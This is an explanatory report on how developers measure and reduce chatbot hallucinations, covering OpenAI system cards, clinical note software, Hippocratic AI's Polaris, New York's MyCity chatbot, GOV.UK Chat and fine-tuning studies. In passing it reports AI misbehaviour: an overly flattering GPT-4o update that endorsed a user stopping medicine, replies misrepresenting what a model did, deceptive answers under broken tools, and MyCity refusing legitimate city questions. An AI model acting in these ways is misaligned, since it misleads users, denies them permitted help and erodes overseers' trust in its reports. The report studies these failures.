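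Two system cards show how much the test itself can change. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December with GPT-5.2, has new results for gpt-5-thinking. According to Aigazine, a news site, the model got 1.1% of claims wrong and made a major error in 7.3% of responses, compared with 4.5% and 4.8% in August 2025. The first rate fell by about three quarters and the second rose by about half. It is hard to see how any single change in the model would cause both, but longer answers or different prompts and grading could.

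Aigazine reports that in the December results, GPT-5.1 Thinking got 1.5% of claims wrong, a higher rate than the model it replaced, and GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% wrong. OpenAI tested all three models in the same round, which makes comparing their rates more reliable than comparing rates from different rounds.

OpenAI has another method that is closer to ordinary use. It takes the beginnings of real conversations with an existing model, has the new model write the next reply, and uses a judge model to check that reply for various kinds of bad behaviour. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted that replies concealing uncertainty would fall by 10% and replies misrepresenting what the model has done would fall by about 30%. It apparently also predicted more fabricated facts, since it plays down the predicted increases by noting that such fabrications are very rare and that the judge for that category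 raises more false alarms.

These predictions are rough. OpenAI tested many categories without correcting for the number of tests, and at its threshold about one in ten unchanged categories would look different by chance. To check the method, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 rewrite replies in people's past conversations with it. The simulated rates of bad behaviour typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 real replies might appear about 7 or 15 times in the simulation. The categories also cover only some factual errors. Still, OpenAI compared these predictions with ordinary use, which it has not done in its published results for the three hallucination sets.

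### An update that made more errors

On 29 October 2026, ChatGPT's free users got a new version of GPT-6 Luna that OpenAI had changed to give shorter, less flattering answers. Plus and Pro subscribers get it only after they use up their messages with the main model. Infobae (2026), citing OpenAI's "Addendum to GPT-6 Luna System Card", reports that the new version had higher factual error rates than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its rates were still lower than those of GPT-5.6 Luna, the free model from August.

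The six measures are probably the claim-level and response-level rates on the three sets of prompts. If so, six worse results are weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because the two rates for each set come from the same answers. If both versions were equally accurate and the two rates always moved together, the newer version would still score worse on all three sets by chance one time in eight. OpenAI shows the error rates only in a chart, and Infobae does not report their size.

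The scores on HealthBench make bad luck a less likely explanation. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of health conversations, in which a grader checks each answer against a list of criteria. Longer answers can meet more criteria simply because they contain more, so OpenAI corrects the score for length. In the August card, the correction was

adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (characters − 2,000) ÷ 500.

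GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 1,514 characters, so the formula raised its score by 2.9 points, from a raw score of 52.1 to 55.0. GPT-5.5 Instant's answers were longer, averaging 1,922 characters, and its score rose by only 0.5 points, from 50.9 to 51.4. The correction therefore increased Sol's lead from 1.2 points to 3.6.

GPT-6 Luna's adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 with the October update, while its answers shrank from 3,361 to 2,970 characters. If OpenAI used the same formula, the shorter answers added about 2.3 points to the new version's adjusted score, and its raw score fell by about 4.5 points, about twice the drop in the adjusted score. On the harder version of the test, the adjusted score fell from 27.2 to 22.8. On HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' questions, it fell by less than a point.

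The score on MentalHealthBench, a separate test, fell by a similar amount, from 51.7 to 48.7. The new score has a standard error of about one point. If the old score was equally uncertain, two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about 3% of the time.

A lower HealthBench score may reflect omissions rather than hallucinations, and shorter answers probably omit more. The six error measures are better evidence of false statements. If each claim had remained as reliable as before, shorter answers should have lowered the response-level error rate.

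OpenAI published the higher error rates with the update, so it knew about them and presumably decided that the change in style justified them. Its test sets revealed that the model had become less accurate, but the company still gave that model to free users.

In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that the main HealthBench test was approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, meaning that the remaining differences in score are a poor measure of real quality. It recommended HealthBench Professional, on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 8.7 points higher than GPT-5.5, compared with half a point higher on the main test.

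### What a set of past failures can prove

Past failures are a biased sample even when every one of them is real. Suppose users ask a chatbot 10,000 questions, and 1,000 are hard for it and 9,000 are easy. The users notice and report every wrong answer. The developers then put the reported questions to the same chatbot again, without changing anything:

| | Hard questions | Easy questions | Total |
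|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of a wrong answer | 80% | 10% | |
| Wrong answers reported | 800 | 900 | 1,700 |
| Wrong again on the rerun | 640 | 90 | 730 |

The chatbot now gets 57% fewer of these questions wrong. On most of the easy questions, it had picked a wrong answer by chance the first time and picks the right one the second time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

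A new model that is a fifth less likely to fail on any question would get 584 of the 1,700 wrong. That is 20% fewer errors than the old model made when rerun, which is the true improvement. Compared with the original answers, the improvement would look like 66%. Rerunning the old model therefore removes the effect of luck, provided that its settings and software have not changed since it gave the original answers.

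OpenAI probably runs its older models again for each comparison, since it states that its figures for them come from their latest versions. The small improvement in July also suggests this. If OpenAI had counted the old model's original answers, every one would have contained an error, and even a mediocre new model would have looked much better.

But a rerun cannot correct for the choice of questions. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions about tax and 1,000 about pensions. The old model gets 80% of the tax questions and 10% of the pension questions wrong, and the new model gets 10% of the tax questions and 80% of the pension questions wrong. Each gives 900 wrong answers, so they are equally accurate overall. The old model's reported failures are 800 tax questions and 100 pension questions. When both models answer those 900, the old one gets 650 wrong and the new one 160. The new model seems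 to make 75% fewer errors because most of the 900 questions are about tax, which it is better at.

Developers could avoid this bias by adding failures that users of the new model report and testing both models on the whole set, or by testing both on a random sample of questions. In practice, models from the same company probably share more weak spots than the two in the example, so the bias should be smaller. If all the reported errors came from a model older than the two being compared, neither has an obvious advantage, but OpenAI says only that the reports came from users of "prior models".

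OpenAI's July results for GPT-5.6 Sol hint at the same effect. OpenAI scored each flagged conversation on whether the new reply contained any factual error and whether it repeated the error the user had reported. Sol repeated reported errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5, but it made only slightly fewer errors overall. If the drop in repeated errors was larger than the drop in overall errors, Sol must have given more replies that avoided the reported error but made a different one. For example, it might now give the tenant the right deadline but the wrong filing fee.

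The second score is therefore useful for checking whether old errors are gone, while the first is more useful for predicting how well the model will answer the next user. Neither score can show that the reports caused the improvement, because a new model usually differs from the old one in its training, instructions and use of search. For example, OpenAI credits the August version of Sol with "better using the sources it finds", and GPT-5.5 Instant was also better at deciding when to search the web.

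Search cannot fully explain the drop in errors, at least for GPT-5. On LongFact and FActScore, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 even when neither could use the web. The model itself had changed, possibly through more computing power, better training text, rewards for accuracy, or training on known failures.

GPT-5's training gives some evidence of how far reducing one kind of failure also reduces others. OpenAI had noticed that earlier models invented information when their search tool was broken or when a user asked about a missing image, so it created tasks with these faults and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete them. In later tests with broken browsing tools, gpt-5-thinking gave a deceptive answer in 11% of cases, compared with 61% for o3. With missing images, the rates were 9% and 87%. On AbstentionBench, which tests more generally whether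 a model declines unanswerable questions, gpt-5-thinking recognised 53% of the cases in which it should decline, compared with 44% for o3.

The improvement was much larger on the kinds of fault that OpenAI had trained its model to avoid than on the broader test. Other differences between the models may explain part of this, and the tests use different scales. A cleaner way to isolate the effect of the reported errors would be to train two copies of a model identically, except that only one learns from those errors, and then compare them on questions that no developer had used. None of OpenAI's published comparisons does this. The company also uses its three sets as a "research signal", so its decisions may suit those prompts better than new ones.

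In 2026, *Nature* reported on a retest, which had not been peer reviewed, of 20 models on 50 published failures. Like OpenAI's flagged conversations, these failures are not a random sample, because researchers tend to publish striking ones. Newer models may also have been trained on the published examples and explanations of what went wrong. To distinguish general improvement from memorised answers, a retest would need to include the models that originally failed and new questions with the same underlying difficulty.

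### What users notice

Users do not report every error, and they often miss the ones that matter most in high-stakes advice. A programmer finds out within seconds that invented code does not run, but a patient who reads a wrong statement about how two drugs interact may never find out. As an example with invented percentages, if a chatbot made 1,000 errors of each kind and users reported 40% of the programming errors and 1% of the medical ones, the flagged errors would include 400 about programming and 10 about medicine. A developer who fixed the most frequently reported problems would work almost entirely on code.

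OpenAI's high-stakes set partly makes up for this, because the company chooses those prompts by subject and has a grader look for errors that no user has reported. But user reports can reveal problems that nobody at the company would have thought to test, such as a rule that applies in only one county, so the two sources are most useful together.

Users' general approval of a tool is an even weaker guide to its accuracy than their reports of particular errors. Researchers compared user reviews of medical GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT) with the tools' hallucination scores and found no relation. Most reviewers cannot check a tool's medical claims, though they can judge whether it is clear, quick and friendly.

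Training a model on users' approval can make it worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company explained that it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions, such as pressing the thumbs-up button, according to Infobae. One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. A user who wants to hear that may well press the thumbs-up button, which would record the answer as a success.

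To find errors like that one, a company has to check conversations that nobody complained about. Clinicians could review a random sample of health conversations each month, including those that users rated highly, and add the errors they find to the test set.

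## Advice and clinical systems revised after each round of testing

Developers can often correct a chatbot's error without retraining the model, by changing its instructions, the documents it searches or the order of its steps. Companies and governments have tried this with clinical notes, phone calls to patients and official advice, and several report large improvements. But they usually changed more than one thing between tests, so it is hard to tell how much their test cases contributed.

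### Finding the step that failed

Suppose the welfare office's chatbot tells a claimant that she can work 20 hours a week and keep her benefit, when the limit is 16. (The rule is invented.) To decide what to change, the developers can follow her question through the system:

1. Do the office's documents contain the current limit? If not, someone has to add or correct the page.
2. Did the search find that page? If not, the developers can divide the pages into different chunks, or have a model rewrite the claimant's question in official terms before the search.
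3. Did the passage reach the model? A passage that the search ranks twelfth never does if the software passes on only the first ten.
4. Did the model use the passage correctly? If it had the right passage and still wrote "20", the developers can reword the instructions, add a step that checks the reply, or switch to another model.

Correcting a page mostly affects answers that draw on that page, but new chunks change the search results for every question, including those the chatbot already answered correctly. An instruction to answer only when a passage states the answer also affects every reply, and may lead the chatbot to refuse questions it used to get right. After either of these broader changes, the developers need to rerun the questions the chatbot passed as well as those it failed.

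### Eighteen experiments with clinical notes

Some doctors use software that turns the transcript of a consultation into a written note. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 experiments with such notes. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI and started from the prompts in the company's product.

Each experiment covered 25 consultations, nearly always from a public collection of mock appointments in general practice. GPT-4 wrote the notes at temperature zero. Two doctors compared every sentence of a note with the transcript and marked it as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. They also looked for clinically relevant statements in the transcript that the note left out. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.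 Each doctor earned £5 per note, so a round of testing cost about £250 plus the senior clinician's time.

Across all the experiments, the doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%), and 84 of these were major. The notes also omitted 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts (3.45%), and 286 of these omissions were major.

The 1.47% is a rate per sentence. Notes averaged 29 sentences, so as many as 42% of the 450 notes could have contained a hallucination. The figure also combines good and bad versions of the software. One failed experiment produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, while one of the best produced three. The total also seems to include 25 notes that doctors wrote for comparison.

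The results of single experiments are more informative:

| Experiment | How GPT-4 wrote the notes | Hallucinations in 25 notes | Omissions in 25 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | from a structured prompt | 9 (4 major) | 138 (24 major) |
| 5 | from a list of facts that it had first extracted | 54 (25 major) | 235 (47 major) |
| 8 | from a revised structured prompt | 1 major, plus minor ones | 84 (10 major) |
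| 6 | in a fixed data format for patient records | 4 | 191 (61 major) |
| 11 | in the same format, after three revisions | 3 (2 major) | 54 (none major) |

Major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 when experiment 5 added a step that turned the conversation into a short list of facts before summarising it, even though a list ought to be easier to summarise than a rambling conversation. If the two methods were equally good and errors occurred independently, a split this uneven would happen about once in 10,000 trials. Asgari and colleagues abandoned the step. They later tried a new template-driven method, which caused more major hallucinations and minor omissions than the prompt from experiment 8.

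The tests therefore helped the company avoid changes that would have made its notes worse. This is a benefit even though it fixes no existing errors. Without the tests, the company might well have released the fact-extraction step as an improvement.

The evidence that revisions reduced omissions is also fairly strong. Between experiments 6 and 11, the researchers added instructions to include important negative findings, keep quantities, and list medicines in a set way. Major omissions fell from 61 to none over the same experiments.

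The evidence on hallucinations is much weaker because there were so few to begin with. The researchers report that major hallucinations fell by 75% between experiments 3 and 8, but the fall was from four to one. If the two prompts were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 38% of the time. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10, and a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

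It is also unclear which part of the revised prompt helped. Asgari and colleagues aimed to change one thing at a time, but the prompt in experiment 8 had a new template and new style rules and no longer included a warning that every decision was "life or death". They credit the style rules and an instruction to write "unknown" when a detail was missing from the transcript.

The researchers compared versions on the same transcripts, so a new version could not look better merely because its consultations were simpler. But they also used the errors on those transcripts to decide what to try next, and they chose experiments 8 and 11 as the best after seeing the results, so both versions would probably make more errors on new consultations. Even without that problem, finding no major omissions in 25 notes is consistent with a major omission in up to 11% of notes.

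Few studies of medical summaries test their systems on data from outside institutions or populations. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, cites a review of 30 in which only two did.

Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best versions made fewer errors than people do. They cite an earlier study in which notes written by people averaged one error and four omissions, but the figures for their own versions include only major errors. With minor omissions included, the notes in experiment 8 averaged 3.4 omissions, only slightly fewer than the four in the earlier study. In experiment 17, notes written by the company's own clinicians contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

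Checking a note is easier than checking advice because everything that belongs in the note is in the transcript. A doctor who marks the chatbot's answer about working hours has to find the rule, check that it is current, and notice which facts the claimant left out. Doctors who check a note also do not have to judge whether the medicine is right, because a faithful note repeats what was said in the consultation, even if the doctor there named the wrong dose.

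The 1.47% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a chatbot gives false advice, although people use it in that context. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence about hallucination in therapy conversations, where a model might invent a treatment or tell a traumatised patient that the symptoms will soon pass. The paper correctly describes the figure as a rate for medical text, but there is no transcript against which to check whether such statements in therapy are true. Even for medical summaries, *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* lists rates from 1.47% to 61.6%.

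### Patient calls over four versions

Hippocratic AI, an American company, sells Polaris, a software system that talks to patients by phone about follow-up care, health education and administrative matters. Polaris does not diagnose. The company paid nurses and doctors to make test calls and flag errors. Its own nurses reviewed the flagged calls and passed the difficult ones to physicians. The company then used the confirmed errors to revise Polaris.

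In total, 5,969 nurses and 265 physicians evaluated 307,038 calls, according to Bhimani (2025), in *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*. Bhimani is a co-founder of the company and its chief medical officer. He reports these results, except for the "wrong but harmless" column, which follows by subtraction:

| Version | Correct advice | Wrong but harmless | Potential minor harm | Potential severe harm |
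|---|---|---|---|---|
| before Polaris | about 80% | | | |
| Polaris 1.0 | 96.79% | 1.83% | 1.32% | 0.06% |
| Polaris 2.0 | 98.75% | 1.02% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Polaris 3.0 | 99.38% | 0.55% | 0.07% | 0.00% |

Incorrect advice fell by about 97%, from about 20% to 0.62%. The clinicians made new calls to each version, so the company could not have achieved this just by correcting answers to a fixed list of questions. A drop this large is also unlikely to be chance if each version received thousands of calls.

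The rates of severe harm are harder to interpret because Bhimani gives only the total number of calls, not the number for each version. If clinicians made 10,000 calls to each version, the rise from 0.06% to 0.10% would be from six cases to ten, which could easily be chance. If they made 100,000 calls to each, it would be from 60 to 100, which would be strong evidence that Polaris 2.0 was more dangerous than the version it replaced, even though its overall accuracy was higher.

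Bhimani writes that the company "eliminated" severe harm concerns in Polaris 3.0. Because of rounding, a rate of 0.00% can include up to four cases in 100,000. Even if clinicians found none in 10,000 calls, the true rate could be as high as 0.03%.

The evidence that corrections from the test calls caused the improvement is weak. Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 3.0* also credits lessons from more than 1.85 million calls with patients, and the company rebuilt the system between versions. It has published no comparison with a version that had the new models but none of the corrections. The nurses who made the test calls may also have changed, and a different group might ask easier questions or flag fewer errors.

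A later paper from the company, *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), comes closer to separating the causes by comparing the error rates of the complete Polaris 4 system with those of its main model alone. This comparison can show how much the software around the main model reduces errors, but not how much any particular batch of test calls reduced them. The paper attributes the results to learning from real conversations and to the design of the whole system rather than to the accuracy of a single model.

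The number of test calls has kept growing, and Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 5.0* advertises more than 725,000, with over 7,500 clinicians. With that many calls, the company could measure the frequency of a rare error precisely, provided the clinicians notice it. But the company that sells the product also chose the test, employed the reviewers and published the results. Outsiders cannot check its grading, whereas critics could check the Stanford team's grades of legal answers.

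### New York City's MyCity chatbot

In autumn 2023, New York City released a chatbot to tell business owners about the city's rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and drew on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages. The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (March 2024) reported that the chatbot said employers could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords could turn away tenants because of their source of income, both of which are illegal. The chatbot also said shops could refuse cash, although the city had banned this in 2020.

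Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the chatbot and told reporters that he had given its developers the journalists' full investigation. The city intended to use the journalists' questions as test cases.

The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) describes how the journalists tested the chatbot again four days after the investigation appeared. A lawyer for tenants had earlier asked it whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if their landlord failed to make repairs, and it had told him no. The journalists asked the same question twice in the same words, and both answers were very different from his. One included a statement that it came from "an AI language model" and not a lawyer, wording the journalists had never seen from the chatbot before. The city may therefore have been changing the system that week.

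The city had also added a warning to the page against using the answers as legal or professional advice. But when the journalists asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. The warning was evidently not in the instructions the model followed.

Four days is too little time to judge whether a chatbot has been fixed. The New York City Comptroller, who audits city agencies, tested the chatbot again in 2025, after the city had expanded it to cover general government services. The *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that it still answered identical questions inconsistently. When the auditors asked whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from the property line, the chatbot replied that it had no information. When they asked again, it gave a detailed answer.

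Small changes in wording had the same effect. The chatbot gave no useful answer about a summer camp for a "kid 5 year old" but gave a detailed one for a "5 year old kid". It could also respond differently to "NYC" and "nyc". The auditors point out that people who write English as a second language may therefore have received worse service.

Many of the failures in 2025 were refusals. When people asked about business licences, trash collection or cash assistance, the chatbot replied that it had information only about New York City government topics, although all three are city government topics. In one analysis, the city found that the chatbot had not answered 23 of 48 questions that it should have answered.

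These refusals may be a side effect of the repairs. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city improved some answers after the investigation but also appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would answer. A strict limit would prevent some illegal advice but also block some legitimate questions. A refusal is safer than telling an employer to take workers' tips, but it doesn't help someone who needs cash assistance.

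The agency in charge of the city's chatbot claimed an accuracy rate of over 95% every week, with almost no hallucinations. The city's auditors found that the agency had divided the number of accurate answers by the number of prompts in one of its records, rather than by the number of questions users had asked. Suppose users asked 1,000 questions, the record contained 900 of them, and 860 answers were accurate. The agency's method would give 96% and the auditors' method 86%. The auditors recalculated the rates for August 2025 as 84.8% to 92.7%. The agency had also left out answers that it classed as having "room for improvement".

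The auditors and the agency had a similar dispute over complaints. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported that 71% of the ratings were negative, while the agency reported negative feedback on about 2.25% of all responses, which treats every user who gave no rating as satisfied. Neither percentage is an error rate, because most users did not rate their answers and unhappy users may have been more likely to leave a rating.

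These figures cannot show whether the chatbot gave less false advice in 2025 than in 2024. The journalists chose their questions to find errors, the city counted answers to its users, and the auditors warn against generalizing from their tests to all of the chatbot's answers. The city could have measured the effect of its repairs by asking the old and new versions both the journalists' questions and similar new ones. When the New York City Comptroller recommended structured tests to find the chatbot's flaws, the agency replied that it already ran them and supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The auditors found too little detail in the summary to tell whether the test had covered inaccurate or inconsistent answers.

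Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. By 4 February, the city had taken it down.

### The GOV.UK Chat pilots

The British government developed its chatbot more slowly. GOV.UK Chat answers questions from the guidance on the government's website. In the first three rounds of testing, which were internal, experts graded the answers and the pages its search retrieved, and this helped the developers choose the system's components. A dozen users then tried it, followed by a pilot with 1,000 invited users. Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that the team ran the larger pilot to keep improving the system and to collect more data, so that it could be more confident in its evaluation.

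In the two public pilots that followed, more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions about subjects such as tax, benefits and visas, according to Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). daily.dev's *GOV.UK chatbot gets smarter but slower as LLMs improve*, a summary of an article in The Register, reports that accuracy rose from 76% to 90% over the pilots. The share of answers that failed the accuracy test therefore fell by more than half, from 24% to 10%.

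Daily.dev attributes the gain to newer language models and to work by the government's data scientists, without saying how much each contributed. The developers could find out by testing the four possible combinations on the same questions. Here is how the results might look, with invented figures for the two combinations in which only one part is new:

| | Old search and instructions | New search and instructions |
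|---|---|---|
| Old model | 76% | 80% |
| New model | 86% | 90% |

In this invented example, the new model adds ten points and the developers' other changes add four. If the figures were reversed, the developers' other changes would account for most of the improvement. Even then, some of those changes might be unrelated to the failures found in testing.

The pilots used questions from the public rather than from staff, and the second pilot brought in new ones. If the experts graded answers to a random sample of the new questions, the 90% score is a better guide to later use than a score on questions the team had already worked through. But the second pilot's questions could have been easier, which would raise the score without any improvement in the system.

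An answer could fail the accuracy test without being false. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* describes a reported answer that left out a threshold and any question to establish whether it applied. The Government Digital Service said such answers were often partly correct but lacked something the guidance required. The hallucination rate is therefore probably below 10%, but a claimant who is not told about a threshold may still make the wrong decision.

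The newer models performed better, but they took an average of 10.7 seconds to reply, which users found too slow. The developers are considering showing parts of an answer while the model is still writing. This would make it harder to check the whole answer before the user reads it, so they are looking for a way to keep the existing safeguards.

In May 2026, the government made the chatbot available in the GOV.UK app. Without it, users would have to search 80,000 pages of guidance, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026). The app had 563,000 registered users that month (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026). They have to opt in to use the chatbot. At the accuracy of the second pilot, it would give about 10,000 false or incomplete answers for every 100,000 questions.

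### Whether more test cases produced the improvements

The four systems differ in how much their makers changed between tests:

| System | Test cases | What changed | New cases for each version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | 25 consultations per experiment | prompts and steps, with the same model | no | major omissions 61 to 0 in one series; hallucinations 9 to 54 after a failed change |
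| Polaris | 307,038 calls over four versions | the whole system | yes | correct advice about 80% to 99.38% |
| MyCity | no fixed set | some answers, warnings, scope | partly | inconsistent after two years, then withdrawn |
| GOV.UK Chat | 26,000 questions over two pilots | newer models, data-science work | yes | accuracy 76% to 90% |

The clinical-note study has the best evidence that particular revisions caused particular results, because the model, its settings and the consultations stayed the same. But the researchers used 25 consultations in every experiment, so their results cannot show what 100 or 1,000 would have achieved. Hippocratic AI used thousands of times as many test cases and reports a larger gain, but it made too many other changes for anyone to attribute the gain to the number of test cases.

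None of these results comes from an experiment that varied only the number of test cases, so they cannot show where the gains level off. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run. The welfare office could freeze its model and documents, reserve 1,000 claimants' questions for testing, and draw random sets of 25, 100 and 400 from the rest. Separate developers would each get one set and the same amount of time to revise the instructions and the search. The office would then test every revised version on the 1,000 reserved questions. It would have to repeat this with several sets of each size, because one set of 25 might happen to expose all the common faults.

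The office would also need a group of developers who revise the chatbot without seeing any failures. Some of the best changes in the clinical-note study, such as telling the model to write "unknown" when a detail was missing, are rules that a careful developer might have written before any testing. If this group did as well as the group with 25 questions, those 25 failures would only have given developers a reason to revise the prompt.

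A thousand held-out questions should be enough to detect a useful difference. Suppose that the version based on 400 questions answered correctly on 4% of the held-out questions where the version based on 25 was wrong, and that the reverse happened on 1%, with both percentages taken over all held-out questions. A test with about 440 questions would then have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. As in the fault-type model, how soon the gains level off would depend on whether most errors come from a few common faults or thousands of rare ones.

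## Training models on collected errors and corrections

Revising a chatbot's instructions or documents doesn't change the language model itself. Developers can also use failed test questions to change the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. If the welfare office's chatbot gives the wrong closing date for a heating grant, the developers add the question and the right date to the training examples. Training then raises the probability the model assigns to each token in the right date.

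A right answer to that question is then poor evidence of how the chatbot handles new ones, as with the published cases in the NOHARM experiment. Rewording the question does not help, since the model has still been trained on the date. The developers have to divide their material by fact, so that all the questions about the heating grant go into the same set, either training or test.

### Teaching a model facts it does not know

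In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied how such training affects a model's other answers. They used Google's PaLM 2-S and short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

They first checked which facts the model already knew by asking each question with ten different sets of example questions in the prompt. Each time, they recorded the greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. They sorted the facts into four groups, then trained separate copies of the model on equally large sets from each group. The last two columns give each copy's share of right answers to new questions:

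| Group | The model's answers before training | Share of facts | Training stopped early | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | greedy answer always right | 24% | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | greedy answer sometimes right | 23% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | only sampled answers ever right | 17% | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | never right | 36% | 37.5% | 25.8% |

After 50 passes through the training set, every copy answered all its training questions correctly. A developer who retested the copy in the last row on the questions it had previously failed would see a perfect score, although it got about three quarters of new questions wrong.

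The training damaged knowledge the model already had. That copy's accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8% between the early stop and the 50th pass. Its accuracy on other unknown facts reached only 3.2%, so learning thousands of missing facts barely helped it with the rest.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. In mixed training sets, its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point, leaving the unknown facts out of the training set made almost no difference. Stopping early therefore prevents most of the damage, but largely because the model has not yet learned the corrections.

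Gekhman and colleagues also trained on sets with different shares of unknown facts and fitted a straight-line formula to the results:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*,

where *k* and *u* are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. If half the set is unknown and the model learns all of it, the cost is 8.3 × 0.5 ≈ 4 percentage points. In the experiment, accuracy with such a set fell from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% after 50 passes. Questions of kinds that did not appear in training suffered too, with a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3. Learning where obscure places are made the model somewhat worse at naming the founders of organisations.

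Some failures, however, involve facts the model has learned but does not produce reliably. Training on these "maybe known" facts gave the best results, and it raised accuracy on other facts in that group to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known facts.

### How the number and type of new facts matter

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, which is now old. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with three small open models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. It counts a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning, so its hallucination rates measure only forgotten facts.

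The training set contained 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The smallest model's accuracy on known facts outside the training set rose to 93% while it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. Its accuracy did not fall when it was trained on known facts alone.

Kaplan and colleagues tried two ways to prevent this. One was to change only the model's attention layers, which determine how much weight each earlier token gets, and leave the rest of the model alone. The other, self-distillation, keeps a frozen copy of the model from early in training and penalises the new version when its token probabilities move away from the copy's:

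total loss = loss on the training answers + λ × distance from the copy's probabilities.

Training reduces the total loss, and λ (here 1) sets the weight of the penalty. These are the results for the smallest model:

| Training | New facts learned | Accuracy on known facts outside the training set |
|---|---|---|
| known facts only | none included | 95.8% |
| known and new facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| known and new facts, attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
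| known and new facts, self-distillation | over 93% | about 91% |

Changing only the attention layers protects old knowledge because the model learns almost none of the corrections, so the method is useful for teaching a style but not for repairing facts. Self-distillation taught the corrections and preserved old knowledge fairly well. In training on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, accuracy on known facts fell 1.7 points from its peak with self-distillation and 7.4 points with standard training.

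Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the number of new facts mattered by training models on up to a million invented ones. The models forgot more as the number grew if the facts were about realistic names, but they forgot almost nothing, even with a million facts, if the facts were about random strings of letters and digits. For example, a model began to give wrong answers about Milan after learning that the fictional city of "Bergadena" is in Greece, but not after learning the same about "Loc_fcfb42".

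New facts seem to interfere with stored facts that the model represents in a similar way. The damage does not come from running out of space. This is a problem for anyone training a chatbot on court deadlines, because the names of counties and courts closely resemble each other.

The mix of examples matters as well as their number. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented biographies that gave each person's birth year, death year, university and subject studied. They taught a small model some of the biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions about them. For one of these four kinds of fact, they replaced 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% or all of the known examples with unknown ones.

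When the remaining known examples of that kind stayed in the training set, accuracy fell slowly at first, then sharply once most of the facts were unknown. When the researchers removed those known examples, leaving only unknown ones of that kind, even a small number of unknown facts caused severe errors. Replacing every known example of that kind with an unknown one cut accuracy on known facts of the same kind by more than half, and the model also did worse on unrelated questions from Wikidata.

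A training set made only of failures comes close to this worst case. If the welfare office trains its chatbot only on 50 closing dates that the chatbot got wrong, every closing date in the training set may be new to the model. Dang and colleagues found that adding a small number of known facts late in training considerably reduced the damage. They think this works because learning new facts reduces the model's attention to the name in the question, and known facts restore it.

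### Taking unknown claims out of the training answers

Developers can instead delete from the training answers whatever the model does not know. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) did this with 3,468 real instruction examples in *Stick to What You Know*. GPT-5-mini split the training answers into single claims and wrote five questions about each factual claim. Qwen3-4B-Base, the small model they intended to train, answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if answers to at least two questions confirmed it and answers to no more than two questions contradicted it. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the training answers without the unknown claims, which made up about a fifth of the factual claims.

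They tested the trained models by asking for biographies of 500 people and checking each claim against the person's Wikipedia page. The number of unsupported claims follows from the published figures:

| | Original training answers | Unknown claims removed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, out of 500 | 4 | 252 |
| Supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Unsupported claims | about 9,000 | about 2,000 |
| Share of claims supported | 36.0% | 56.2% |

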